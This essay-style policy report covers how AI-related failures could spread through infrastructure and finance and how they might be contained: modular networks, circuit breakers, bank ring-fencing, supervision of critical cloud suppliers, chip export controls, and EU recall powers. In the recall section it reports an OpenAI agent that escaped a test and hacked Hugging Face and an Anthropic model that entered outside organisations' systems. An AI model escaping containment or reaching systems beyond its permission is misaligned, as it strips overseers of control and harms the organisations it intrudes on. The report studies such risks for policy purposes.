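For example, if the chance of a catastrophe were 1% and Q were 99%, catastrophes would contribute 0.01% to the total. Nobody has measured either number. The formula shows that evidence about large disasters answers only part of the question. Past disasters have killed enormous numbers of people without ending civilisation everywhere, which is a reason to expect Q to be high, but a new kind of disaster could be different.

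### How plausible the whole sequence is

People who think global collapse is unlikely can point to geography, manual fallback and repair. The world's population is spread over many countries with different equipment, and some communities depend much less on computers than others. Extinction would require every one of them to fail. People can often work without the failed systems. In December 2015, attackers remotely cut the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers drove to the substations, closed the switches by hand and restored power within about six hours.

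Those who find the sequence plausible reply that these protections are weakening. Ukraine's engineers still knew how to run the grid by hand, but Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to displace the workers who could do this in America. Manual controls are of little use if nobody has practised using them. Geography also protects people less when distant countries use the same software.

The protections can also fail together, like the hospital's two computer systems. Suppose a serious fault meets four barriers, corresponding to the four later steps, and each fails in 10% of crises. If they fail independently, all four fail together once in 10,000 crises. Now suppose that in one crisis out of 100, something such as a loss of all communications gives each barrier an 80% chance of failing. If each still fails in 10% of crises overall, all four now fail together about once in 240 crises. Multiplying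 the failure rates as if they were independent can therefore make a disaster look far less likely than it is. These figures are illustrative, and the true ones may differ.

The two sides may differ most in repair. Spain recovered within a day partly because its generators had disconnected before the high voltage could damage them, so operators could switch them on again. A large transformer can take two years or more to replace, so a grid with many wrecked transformers would take far longer to repair. Repair also depends on the cause having stopped, as it has once engineers have dealt with a voltage surge. An attacker with a capable AI agent could look for another way in, and the agent could keep working while repair crews rested.

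Even so, a failure could cause a worldwide collapse only if it struck most countries at about the same time and either destroyed equipment or kept returning. It would also have to outlast people's stocks of food and fuel, and people would have to be unable to improvise workarounds. No known software or power grid failure has come close to this. The evidence is much better for disruptions that affect a region or an industry for hours or days, and AI agents could plausibly make those more frequent or more severe.

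Geography and repair crews offer less protection against a gradual loss of control, which needs no catastrophe. People could hand over one decision after another to AI, with power and shops still running normally, until they no longer had the knowledge or institutions to take the decisions back. Sienicki and Sienicki do not treat delegation itself as a loss of control. An organisation can still reverse it if its staff know how to do the work and it has a workable alternative. It can test this by running without the AI for a day.

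## Building systems so that damage stays local

When a technology is already everywhere and nobody can recall it, people can still change how they build and connect systems to keep failures from spreading. The aim is that premise 4, that a technology's faults do not stay local, no longer holds. One of several such remedies is a manual fallback, which a company has if it can run for a day without its AI.

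### Lessons from the banking crisis

Many proposals for keeping damage local came out of the 2008 financial crisis. In *Rethinking the financial network*, Haldane (2009), then responsible for financial stability at the Bank of England, compared the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers with the SARS outbreak. Net payouts on the contracts that insured Lehman's debts came to only about $5 billion, but fear led banks to stop lending to one another, and the world economy shrank.

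Haldane blamed the structure of the network. Each bank had tried to make itself safer by diversifying, but they had all moved into the same kinds of business, so the system as a whole became less diverse. Regulators made this worse by judging banks one at a time. He found no relationship between a bank's size and the capital cushion the rules required, and on a simpler measure the biggest banks had, if anything, thinner cushions. He wanted regulators to protect the network's hubs first, as in an immunisation campaign.

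Haldane also wanted to divide the system into parts that could fail separately. He illustrated this with a parable by the economist Herbert Simon, in which two watchmakers build watches of 1,000 parts. Tempus adds the parts one by one, and if the telephone interrupts him, the unfinished watch falls to pieces. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, then joins the units in tens, so an interruption loses him only the unit in his hands. If each part carries a 1% chance of interruption, Tempus finishes about 44 watches in every million attempts. Hora finishes about nine in ten of the units he starts, a rate Haldane mistakenly gives for whole watches, each of which takes 111 units. Counting work that has to be redone, Hora fits about 1,200 parts for every finished watch, and Tempus about 2.3 million.

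One of Haldane's proposals goes in the opposite direction, toward centralization. He recommended central counterparties, which stand between the buyer and seller in every trade. They replace a tangle of debts with a single hub, so each bank has to worry about only one partner. But everyone then depends on the hub, and Haldane admitted that this helps only if the hub's resilience is "beyond question".

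Helbing's *Globally networked risks and how to respond* extended the argument in 2013 to power grids, epidemics, crowds and computer networks. He recommended limiting the size of systems, using fewer links, and adding weak points that, like fuses, break first in places where the damage will be small. He also suggested slowing down processes that move too fast to control, for example with a tax on share trades that starts when prices fall.

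One of Helbing's simulations also gives a reason to act early. In it, 2,500 nodes share a repair budget. Each healthy node adds one unit every round, and each repair uses 80. Once about 3% of the nodes are infected, repairs use up the budget faster than the healthy nodes can refill it, and when it runs out the infection spreads explosively.

He says much less about who would make companies and governments do any of this. *Global governance dimensions of globally networked risks* argues that recommendations from this kind of research rest on naive assumptions about how states and other organisations behave.

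### What each remedy blocks

| Remedy | Failure it blocks | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity: few links between groups | A cascade that travels along links | A flaw that every group already has |
| Spare capacity | Overload, when neighbours take on a failed part's work | A loss bigger than the reserve |
| Diversity of suppliers | Common-mode failure | Mistakes that different suppliers share |
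| Automatic circuit breaker | A cascade too fast for people to stop | A fault its designers did not expect |
| Manual fallback | Loss of a service that others depend on | A failure that outlasts the staff, or work they no longer know how to do |

No single remedy works against every kind of failure. Automatic disconnection stopped the Iberian blackout at the French border, but it does nothing about a flaw that both sides share. Diversity among a system's parts can help with shared flaws, as can a backup. Helbing insists that a backup should work on different principles from the main system, so that one cause cannot disable both. He also argues that when the parts of a system differ, the weakest tend to fail first, which serves as a warning.

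Manual fallback is the easiest of these protections to lose without noticing. In *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, Price (2026) warns that employers may stop training people for essential work if they assume permanent automation is close. The paper's title suggests keeping a reserve of such workers as the remedy.

### What it costs to divide a network

Suppose 1,000 firms are so closely linked that a fault in one reaches them all. Somebody divides them into ten groups of 100. A fault still stops every firm in the group where it starts, but it has only a 10% chance of passing from there to each of the other nine groups, and it spreads no further. The expected loss is then

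100 + (9 × 10% × 100) = 190 firms

instead of 1,000. Much of the benefit depends on stopping the fault after one step. If every affected group could pass it on with the same 10% chance, the expected loss would be about 300.

If such a fault occurs once in ten years and costs each affected firm $1 million, the undivided network loses an average of $100 million a year and the divided one $19 million, so dividing it saves each firm an average of $81,000 a year. If lost trade and duplicated equipment cost each firm more than that, the firms are better off on average keeping the network undivided. They may still prefer to divide it if they could not survive a year in which the whole network failed at once.

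Firms in different groups also lose the ability to help one another. Suppose each firm's main computer breaks down on 1% of days, independently of the others, and the firms share a stock of spares. The undivided network needs 21 spares to keep shortages to fewer than one day in 1,000. If it is split into ten separate groups, each group needs five spares to meet the same standard, or 50 in all. An undivided network handles small, unrelated failures better, and these are most of the failures that firms see.

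### What happened when stock exchanges stopped trading

Stock exchanges have used circuit breakers since the crash of October 1987. Under the current American rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close. A 13% fall stops trading again, and a 20% fall ends it for the day.

In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, the index reached the 7% limit on four days. It closed 7.6% down on 9 March, 9.5% down on 12 March, 12% down on 16 March and 5.2% down on 18 March. On three of the four days, prices ended lower than when trading stopped, but the index never reached the 13% limit. An industry working group concluded a year later that the halts had calmed the market and done no harm. But its members included the exchanges that run the halts, and nobody can know how far prices would have fallen if trading had continued.

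A trading halt can also hasten the selling it is meant to interrupt. Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing modeled this in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024). As prices approach the limit, investors who have borrowed to buy shares want to reduce their holdings before a halt prevents them from selling. Their selling pushes prices down and makes the halt more likely, a pattern economists call the magnet effect.

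In January 2016, China's stock exchanges began halting trading for 15 minutes when the market fell 5% and closing for the day when it fell 7%. On the fourth day of the new rules, the market reached both limits within half an hour of opening, and regulators suspended the system that evening. The rules may have sped up the fall, because the limits were so close together that traders returning from the first halt had good reason to sell before the second. The American limits are further apart, which may be why the same thing did not happen there in 2020.

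People may sell faster when they expect an exchange to close. A power grid does not have this problem, because electric current does not increase just because a breaker is about to open. The problem could arise with AI agents, because trading agents that learned an exchange was likely to close might sell even faster than people do. Designers of circuit breakers for markets, or for anything else that can anticipate them, have to consider what happens just before the limit is reached as well as after.

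### Separating household deposits from investment banking

Haldane thought American banking had become more fragile after the repeal of the Glass-Steagall Act, which had kept ordinary banks apart from investment banks for most of the twentieth century. Britain later adopted a milder separation called ring-fencing. Since January 2019, its largest banks have had to keep the deposits of households and small businesses in a company legally separate from their investment bank.

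The ring fence is mainly meant to keep ordinary banking going if the investment bank collapses. No large British bank has collapsed since it took effect in 2019, so nobody knows how well it would work. In 2022 a government-appointed panel expected the ring fence's benefits to shrink as separate rules for winding up failed banks took effect.

Its side effects are clearer. Matthieu Chavaz and David Elliott, economists at the Bank of England, found that banking groups lent more to home buyers because they could no longer use household deposits to fund investment banking. Mortgages became cheaper, but the groups offered fewer credit lines to large companies. The big banks gained a larger share of the mortgage market, and smaller lenders responded by taking more risk. The government had also expected the change to cost the banks billions of pounds a year.

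Ring-fencing also makes it harder for parts of a banking group to support each other. In March 2023, when the British arm of Silicon Valley Bank was close to failing, HSBC's ring-fenced bank bought it for £1. The Treasury had to exempt HSBC from some of the ring-fencing rules so that it could supply its new subsidiary with cash. The exemption worked, but it depended on ministers acting over a weekend, and they might not manage that in a crisis that hit several banks at once.

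Bankers disagree about whether the ring-fence is worth its cost. In 2025 the heads of HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest and Santander UK asked the government to abolish it, while the head of Barclays wanted to keep it.

### Supervising the suppliers that banks share

Ring-fencing separates one part of a bank from another, but both parts may rent computers from the same cloud company. Under the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, three EU financial regulators jointly decide which of these shared suppliers are critical and then supervise them. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), the regulators began with registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts. In 2009, Haldane had asked for a similar record, a map of the debts between banks, and argued that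 the authorities would have to collect it because it was in nobody's individual interest to do so.

European regulators considered how important each supplier was to the financial system, how easily customers could replace it and how concentrated the market was (PayTechLaw, *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*). In November 2025 they named 19 companies as critical. Britain has a similar scheme and named its first four suppliers in July 2026. It added five more on 17 November (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

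| Type of supplier | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud and software | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle |
| Computer services and consulting | Accenture, Capgemini, Kyndryl, NTT Data, Tata Consultancy Services | None |
| Telecommunications | Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Orange | None |
| Data centres | Equinix, InterXion | None |
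| Financial data and technology | Bloomberg, FIS, LSEG Data and Risk | BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge, Form3 |

EU supervisors can demand information, inspect a supplier and recommend changes. They can fine a supplier up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day it refuses to cooperate. In Britain, regulators can require suppliers to test how they would cope with set scenarios, report incidents in stages and submit to outside reviews, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*. The regulators supervise only the services that matter to the financial system, and banks remain responsible for the risks from their own suppliers.

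Both schemes try to make the hubs sturdier, but neither divides the network. A supplier can pass every test and still take on more banks, which would make its next failure worse. Scenario tests also miss failures that nobody thought to include. An examiner might well have approved of the duplicate programs behind Amazon's October 2025 outage without foreseeing how they would interfere with each other. That outage came before either scheme had designated any suppliers, so neither has much of a record.

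Specialist AI companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are missing from both lists. A committee of MPs recommended in January 2026 that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. By mid-November the Treasury had designated cloud providers but no specialist AI companies. Regulators may soon be better able to judge whether it should designate them too. Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* explains that from 2027 British financial firms will have to report more detail about the suppliers they rely on.

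### Limiting what AI can do in infrastructure

Outside finance, the rules for AI are looser. American security agencies and their counterparts in six other countries have published guidance for companies that use AI to run industrial equipment. According to Utility Dive, the guidance has four principles: understanding the risks, assessing whether AI is necessary, governing the models and providing fail-safes.

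Pendleton and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in December 2026, want governments and companies to go further and apply to AI the practices that have made other new technologies safe enough for critical systems. They point out that the same fault does far more harm in some places than in others. A faulty AI model might cause a needless fraud alert at a bank but a power or water outage at a utility. They also think the current investment boom makes this a good time to act, because companies spending so heavily on AI can afford to make it resilient. This is plausible, though a company racing to build data centres may care more about the delay than the money.

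Thapa and colleagues, the CSIRO researchers, propose a more specific approach called bounded deployment, in which the operator limits what an AI system may do, what it can connect to and how much damage a mistake could cause. In their example, a grid company's assistant recommends an unsafe switching action. The company could let the assistant read manuals and suggest actions, but give it no direct control over switches. A separate program could check each suggestion against the grid's safe limits. Engineers would approve the ones that passed and keep a way to reverse them.

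The separate check matters because the operator in that example was tired and accepted the bad advice. Limiting the system's connections would also help, because it would prevent other software from reusing the false information.

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, likewise want to limit the autonomy of AI in infrastructure. They argue that AI systems cope with uncertainty that statistics can describe but struggle with cascading failures and crises outside their training. If so, an operator might let AI schedule routine maintenance but take back control in an emergency. People would then take over when the work is hardest, perhaps after months without practice, so a company that adopts this rule also has to pay for regular drills.

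### Why firms may spend too little on resilience

Each of these remedies costs money, and much of the benefit goes to somebody else. In the undivided network of 1,000 firms, where a fault spreads to everyone once in ten years, each firm loses $100,000 a year on average. Suppose each firm could pay $30,000 a year for a circuit breaker that stopped its own faults from reaching the others. A firm that installed one alone would still suffer its own faults and everyone else's, so it would gain nothing. But if all 1,000 installed one, each would pay $30,000 and avoid nearly all of the $100,000 loss. Without a rule or an agreement, no firm has a reason to install one before the others do.

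Customers, insurers and courts can supply part of the missing incentive. If a bank refuses to buy from a supplier with a record of failures, the supplier may invest in reliability to win it back. Form3, one of the companies on the British list, says it runs its payment service on several cloud providers at once, and it has an interest in telling customers so. Customers can apply this pressure only if they can see the risk. Companies often have commercial and legal reasons to keep such information from outsiders, according to Forscey and colleagues, who in 2022 called efforts to manage systemic cyber risk "ad hoc and uncoordinated".

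Governments can also weaken this incentive. Haldane showed that, before the crisis, larger banks were more likely to expect a government rescue, which gave them less reason to protect themselves. A cloud company that hospitals and banks cannot do without might come to expect a rescue too.

The case for rules is therefore good where a firm's failure mostly hurts others, but rules also have drawbacks. Somebody has to pay for supervision, and Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026) reports that the British regulators are consulting until January 2027 on how to recover that cost. Companies that work across borders may also face several sets of demands. Bloomberg, which is on both lists, responded to its British designation by calling for "a coherent global approach".

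Rules can also make firms more alike. If a regulator required every airline to install the same protective software, it would create a new shared component. Companies had also bought CrowdStrike's product to make themselves safer. Regulators can reduce this danger by specifying what a protection has to achieve, such as restoring service within four hours, and letting each firm choose how to do it.

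## Controlling the choke points a technology depends on

European and British supervisors can give orders to a cloud company only because it does business in their territory. According to Premise 5, this limit is general, and no authority reaches across the whole system. But the connections that spread a technology also concentrate the flows it needs. A government doesn't have to reach every user if most of those flows pass through a node in its territory. A node or supplier in that position is a choke point, and whoever controls it can restrict everyone who relies on it. Governments use these hubs as a source of power, unlike public health workers, who protect hubs to keep an infection from spreading.

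### How governments use hubs

In *Weaponized Interdependence*, the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) argue that globalisation concentrated power, although many scholars had expected it to scatter power because a network offers so many routes between any two points. Newcomers to a network tend to connect to members that already have many links, and a service becomes more useful as more people join it. The resulting hubs are hard to displace because a rival has to persuade many users to move together, as in Arthur's model of lock-in. Most hubs are in rich countries, especially the United States.

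A government with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where one guard could observe every inmate. The government can also cut others off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. Both require domestic laws and agencies that can make the hub's owner comply.

Their main example is SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks. European and American banks founded it in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a system owned by a single New York bank. In 1977, about 500 firms in 22 countries used SWIFT. By 2016, it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries, and nearly every large bank depended on it.

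In 1992 an international body that fights money laundering asked SWIFT for its records, and SWIFT refused. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed SWIFT's records. SWIFT found the subpoena hard to resist because it kept a copy of its data in Virginia. The Treasury then searched the records for terrorist financing, and the programme stayed secret until newspapers revealed it in 2006.

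Cutting Iran off from SWIFT took both the United States and the European Union. In February 2012 a US Senate committee backed a measure to punish SWIFT if it kept serving Iranian banks. In March the EU, which had legal authority over SWIFT, banned it from serving the sanctioned banks, and SWIFT disconnected them. Reconnection became one of Iran's main aims in the talks that led to the 2015 agreement limiting its nuclear programme. The EU had also stopped buying Iranian oil in 2012, so nobody can say how much of the pressure on Iran came from losing access to SWIFT.

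*The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines the practice as exploiting a position in a network to gain "a bargaining advantage". This fits the Iranian case well, because the advantage lasted only as long as the agreement. In 2018 the United States left the agreement and threatened SWIFT again. SWIFT cut off Iranian banks although the EU objected, which suggests that a sufficiently powerful government can sometimes use a hub without its host's consent. The cutoff was supposed to restrain Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran responded by enriching uranium further than it had before the agreement, reaching 60% in 2021 while its banks were still cut off.

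The United States used the internet's choke points mostly to gather intelligence rather than to shut other countries out. About 300 cables carry 97% of the traffic between continents, and American companies run many of the largest services. American intelligence agencies collected data from both the cables and the services. But the government had few legal means of making those companies exclude other countries, and successive presidents thought an open internet served American interests. Farrell and Newman also point out that some markets have no hub to control. Oil, for instance, comes from so many sellers that a buyer refused by one can usually find another.

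### Why nuclear weapons have spread slowly

In 1963, President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. More than 60 years later, nine countries have them. The basic physics is public, but building a weapon still requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope needed for uranium weapons, which normally use uranium enriched to about 90%. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb. Extracting that much would take 3.5 tonnes of natural uranium even if a plant recovered all the uranium-235. Real plants fail to recover a good deal of it, so they have to process more. They also need thousands of centrifuges, which are difficult to build and hide.

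Inspectors therefore keep track of the material. Under safeguards agreements, governments declare what they hold, and the IAEA checks the declarations with measurements, seals, cameras and visits. The main exporting countries also restrict sales of equipment for making it. Libya shows how much the physical input matters. It bought centrifuge parts and a bomb design from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's smuggling network, but never got a working enrichment plant and gave up its programme in 2003.

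Safeguards can detect signs of a nuclear weapons programme, but they cannot stop a determined government from pursuing one. Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors until 1991. North Korea expelled them in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later. After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites in June 2025, the IAEA could no longer verify the whereabouts of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%.

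Controls on nuclear material also don't fully explain why nuclear weapons haven't spread further. Japan and Germany could probably have built them decades ago, but they relied on American protection and signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. South Africa built six and dismantled them. Material controls better explain why no terrorist group has nuclear weapons than why countries like Japan and Germany don't.

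### Who controls the supply of AI chips

The supply of advanced AI chips is also highly concentrated. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns on silicon, and TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the most advanced chips, including those designed by the American company Nvidia. No country owns the whole supply chain. A speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma* advises European leaders to build on their strength in companies like ASML instead of seeking total independence. If Europe controls something that American AI companies need, it can bargain for access to their models.

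The United States gets much of its power over this chain by claiming authority over chips made abroad with American technology. It has restricted sales of the best of these chips to China since October 2022. But a Chinese company could still legally rent chips that it could not import, for example in Malaysia. In August, after Moonshot had released Kimi K3, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that an American agency was studying how Chinese companies rented chips this way.

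Chips are harder to track than weapons material. Manufacturers produce millions of them a year, and most customers want them for ordinary business. A chip rented remotely doesn't cross a border to reach the customer, so customs officers have nothing to inspect.

### The American rule on renting chips

On 19 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tried to close this gap with a rule that its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) said was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips that they know will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. They also need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia,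 Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies operating there.

The rule limits each data centre, or group of data centres linked to work as one, to 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of computing power. Nvidia's H200 chip rates about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 of them. This is far too few to train a leading model in a reasonable time. But Kimi K3 needs only about 16 of these chips to run, so 760 could run 47 copies. The rule is therefore much better at restricting the development of new models than the use of existing ones.

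It also repealed most of an earlier rule that the government had stopped enforcing in May 2025, including a category for controlling exports of AI model weights. The government thus tightened a control on a product that has to be manufactured while dropping one on model weights, which people can copy.

Companies reacted quickly. In the week the government announced the rule, Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. Earlier in November, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) had reported that the company was looking for chips in Europe. The research firm SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the announcement (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026). Data centres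 that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut them off.

People familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the company normally leaves six months between major releases and expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). This forecast comes from unnamed people and was made a week after the rule took effect. It also assumes a complete loss of access, which the rule does not impose on data centres below the limit.

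Limited access to chips also only partly explains delays at Chinese companies. Z.AI, a rival of Moonshot, missed a planned November release partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. American AI companies control this choke point themselves, since Chinese developers need access to their models to copy the answers. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes developers under pressure from both chip restrictions and barriers to distillation.

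### Slowing a technology and stopping it

If Moonshot released a model every year instead of every six months, with the same improvement in each release, it would take two years to make one year's progress. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that Chinese models could be up to nine months behind their competitors. These delays would be serious for a business, but Chinese laboratories would still be developing more capable models.

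Chinese laboratories have several ways to limit the damage from chip restrictions. SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have already reached China. If each chip uses between 1.5 and 2 kilowatts, including cooling, that is 750,000 to a million chips. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to train models at home and run them on overseas chips, which would make the best use of a limited supply.

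Developers can also get more from the chips they have. In November Z.AI released a model with 750 billion parameters that the company says performs as well as models with two to three trillion.

Huawei offers a Chinese alternative to Nvidia. It cannot use ASML's most advanced machines, so its chips are less efficient, but it can compensate by connecting more of them. In 2025 it began selling a system of 384 chips that, by SemiAnalysis's estimate, had about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's 72-chip system and used about four times the electricity. China has plenty of electricity, so the harder limit is production. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia and needs several to replace each Nvidia chip. As it makes more, the delay that American controls cause should shrink.

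Chip controls don't affect the open-weight models that Chinese companies have already published, but delaying the next ones can still help if people use the time. Suppose an American laboratory has a model that can find serious flaws in hospital software, and open-weight developers will match it in six months. Hospitals need nine months to fix the flaws. If chip controls delay the open-weight developers by another six months, hospitals that start right away will finish three months before those developers catch up. If the hospitals wait until the first attack to start, the controls will only have postponed the damage.

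### Suleyman's ten steps

Suleyman values choke points for the same reason. In *The Coming Wave* he proposes ten steps towards containment:

1. Fund far more work on safety engineering, as the United States once funded the Apollo programme.
2. Audit AI systems to check that their safety measures work.
3. Slow development, perhaps with export controls, to buy time.
4. Get critics to build technology themselves.
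5. Give companies a social purpose as well as a profit motive.
6. Have governments build technology, set standards and train their own experts.
7. Negotiate international agreements, as countries did for nuclear weapons.
8. Win the support of the people who develop the technology.
9. Build popular movements for containment.
10. Make the other nine steps reinforce one another.

He says the third step would slow the spread of technology only "for some period of time and in some areas", but calls the time gained invaluable. The plan depends on this time because safety research, audits and treaties take years.

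Mitcham and Fuchs, reviewing the book for Issues in Science and Technology, find many of the proposals "deeply naive and unrealistic". They think the Apollo comparison fails because sending people to the moon was a difficult but well-defined engineering problem, whereas making AI safe worldwide is more like ending poverty. This objection is persuasive, since engineers could tell when they had reached the moon, but nobody agrees on what would count as making AI safe. Mitcham and Fuchs also doubt that any country or international body could detect and prevent dangerous AI everywhere.

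The doubt about a world authority weakens the case for the treaties more than the case for the chip controls. American officials could disrupt Moonshot's plans because they had authority over the suppliers of a part that Moonshot could not easily replace, so they did not have to find every Chinese data centre. An agreement to limit AI everywhere would be much harder, since several countries would have to accept inspections, as they do for nuclear material.

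In a 2023 interview reported in Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman*, Suleyman said people could keep control of AI because it needs chips and fibre-optic cables. He added that, even for open-source models, the internet is "quite a well-policed environment". His point about hardware holds for training large models, but his claim about the internet is hard to accept after the ChainDrop worm. Only 19% of the 213 experts Axios surveyed were confident that humans would stay in control of AI, though the survey covered much more than choke points.

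### The costs of using a choke point

Using a choke point gives potential targets a reason to find a way around it. Suppose losing access to a payment network would cost a country $50 billion, and its government sees a 1% chance of this each year. The expected loss is $500 million a year, so the government would not pay $2 billion a year for a substitute. If the network's controllers then cut off a neighbouring country, the government might raise its estimate to 10%. The expected loss would rise to $5 billion a year, and the substitute would be worth buying. Once the substitute works, the threat of being cut off from the original network is much weaker.

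When Western politicians discussed removing Russia from SWIFT in 2014, Russia's central bank began to build a replacement. President Putin said that the Americans were "cutting the branch they are sitting on". By the time the EU removed seven Russian banks from SWIFT in March 2022, the Russian system could carry payments inside the country. According to Farrell and Newman, China reconsidered its reliance on foreign chips after the United States barred suppliers from selling to ZTE in 2018.

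Hubs last because substitutes for them often work badly. After the United States left the Iran agreement, European governments set up a company called INSTEX to trade with Iran outside the American financial system. It completed one transaction and closed in 2023. Farrell and Newman think American allies are best placed to build alternatives, and that the main danger to American power is that the United States will eventually drive them to do so. The November rule also tests allies' patience, because data centres in countries that have no quarrel with the United States have lost customers.

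Whoever controls a choke point may also use it for other purposes. Suleyman told Axios that governments should license the most powerful AI, and that they could apply the thinking behind export controls at home to limit who develops it. At the time, he ran Inflection, an AI company that might have gained from rules that kept smaller rivals out. The US Treasury's secret use of SWIFT's records shows that a government can also exploit a hub to watch people without their knowledge.

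The controller's priorities can also change. In January 2026 the United States made it easier to sell H200-class chips to China, replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review under strict conditions, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. In May it reminded exporters that the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies also needed licences, after reports that some had been buying chips without them (Quartz, 2026). The November rule was stricter still. A company that expects the policy to change within a year may wait rather than give up a project.

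More fundamentally, the United States is using the controls to keep a rival behind, not to contain AI. It wants American companies to continue developing more powerful models and selling them around the world. When BIS announced the November rule, it said the country was committed to "promoting the global adoption of American technology". The controls do show that premise 5 is too strong, because a government that controls a scarce input can restrict companies far outside its territory. But to contain AI as a whole, the United States and its partners would also have to ration chips to their own companies, which use far more of them than Moonshot does.

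## Ordering a recall or a shutdown, and who could do it

Chip controls can delay the next AI model, but they can't stop one that is already in use and causing harm. Somebody would have to order its developer to withdraw it or, if the developer has lost control of it, cut the networks through which it acts. Several governments can order a developer to withdraw a model, contrary to premise 5, which implies that nobody has enough authority to take either step. Cutting a network is much harder.

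### Europe's power of recall

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act explicitly allows the European Commission to ask the developer of a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many kinds of task, like Claude or GPT) to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, which are the products that companies build on models. Withdrawing a system means keeping it from new customers, and recalling it means getting it back from existing customers or disabling it.

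The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93* states that the Commission "may request" these measures, but a developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, that is up to €1.2 billion. Before making a request, the Commission can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer and make any promises the developer offers there legally binding. This suits a problem that develops over months, but the Commission would probably have to skip it in an emergency.

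These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that they went to more than 30 developers. On 11 September, after several incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases". Cornelißen notes that this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised this possibility in connection with particular incidents.

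The Commission has so far requested information but has not ordered a recall. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, says the AI Office sent requests to both companies because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The requests concerned an OpenAI agent that had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model that had got into the systems of three outside organisations.

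These incidents may fall outside the Act, which exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. Even if the Act applies, a recall would be an odd remedy because the model would have no customers.

The AI Office may also lack the staff to use its powers well. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which Pour Demain, a policy group, judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

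### American promises and an American order

No US law sets out a similar power. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Its four points mostly cover internal controls, independent audits and oversight by company boards. The accord is not legally binding, as the headline of Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* suggests.

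The White House published the accord's first deadlines on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim for an independent board committee to have met to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

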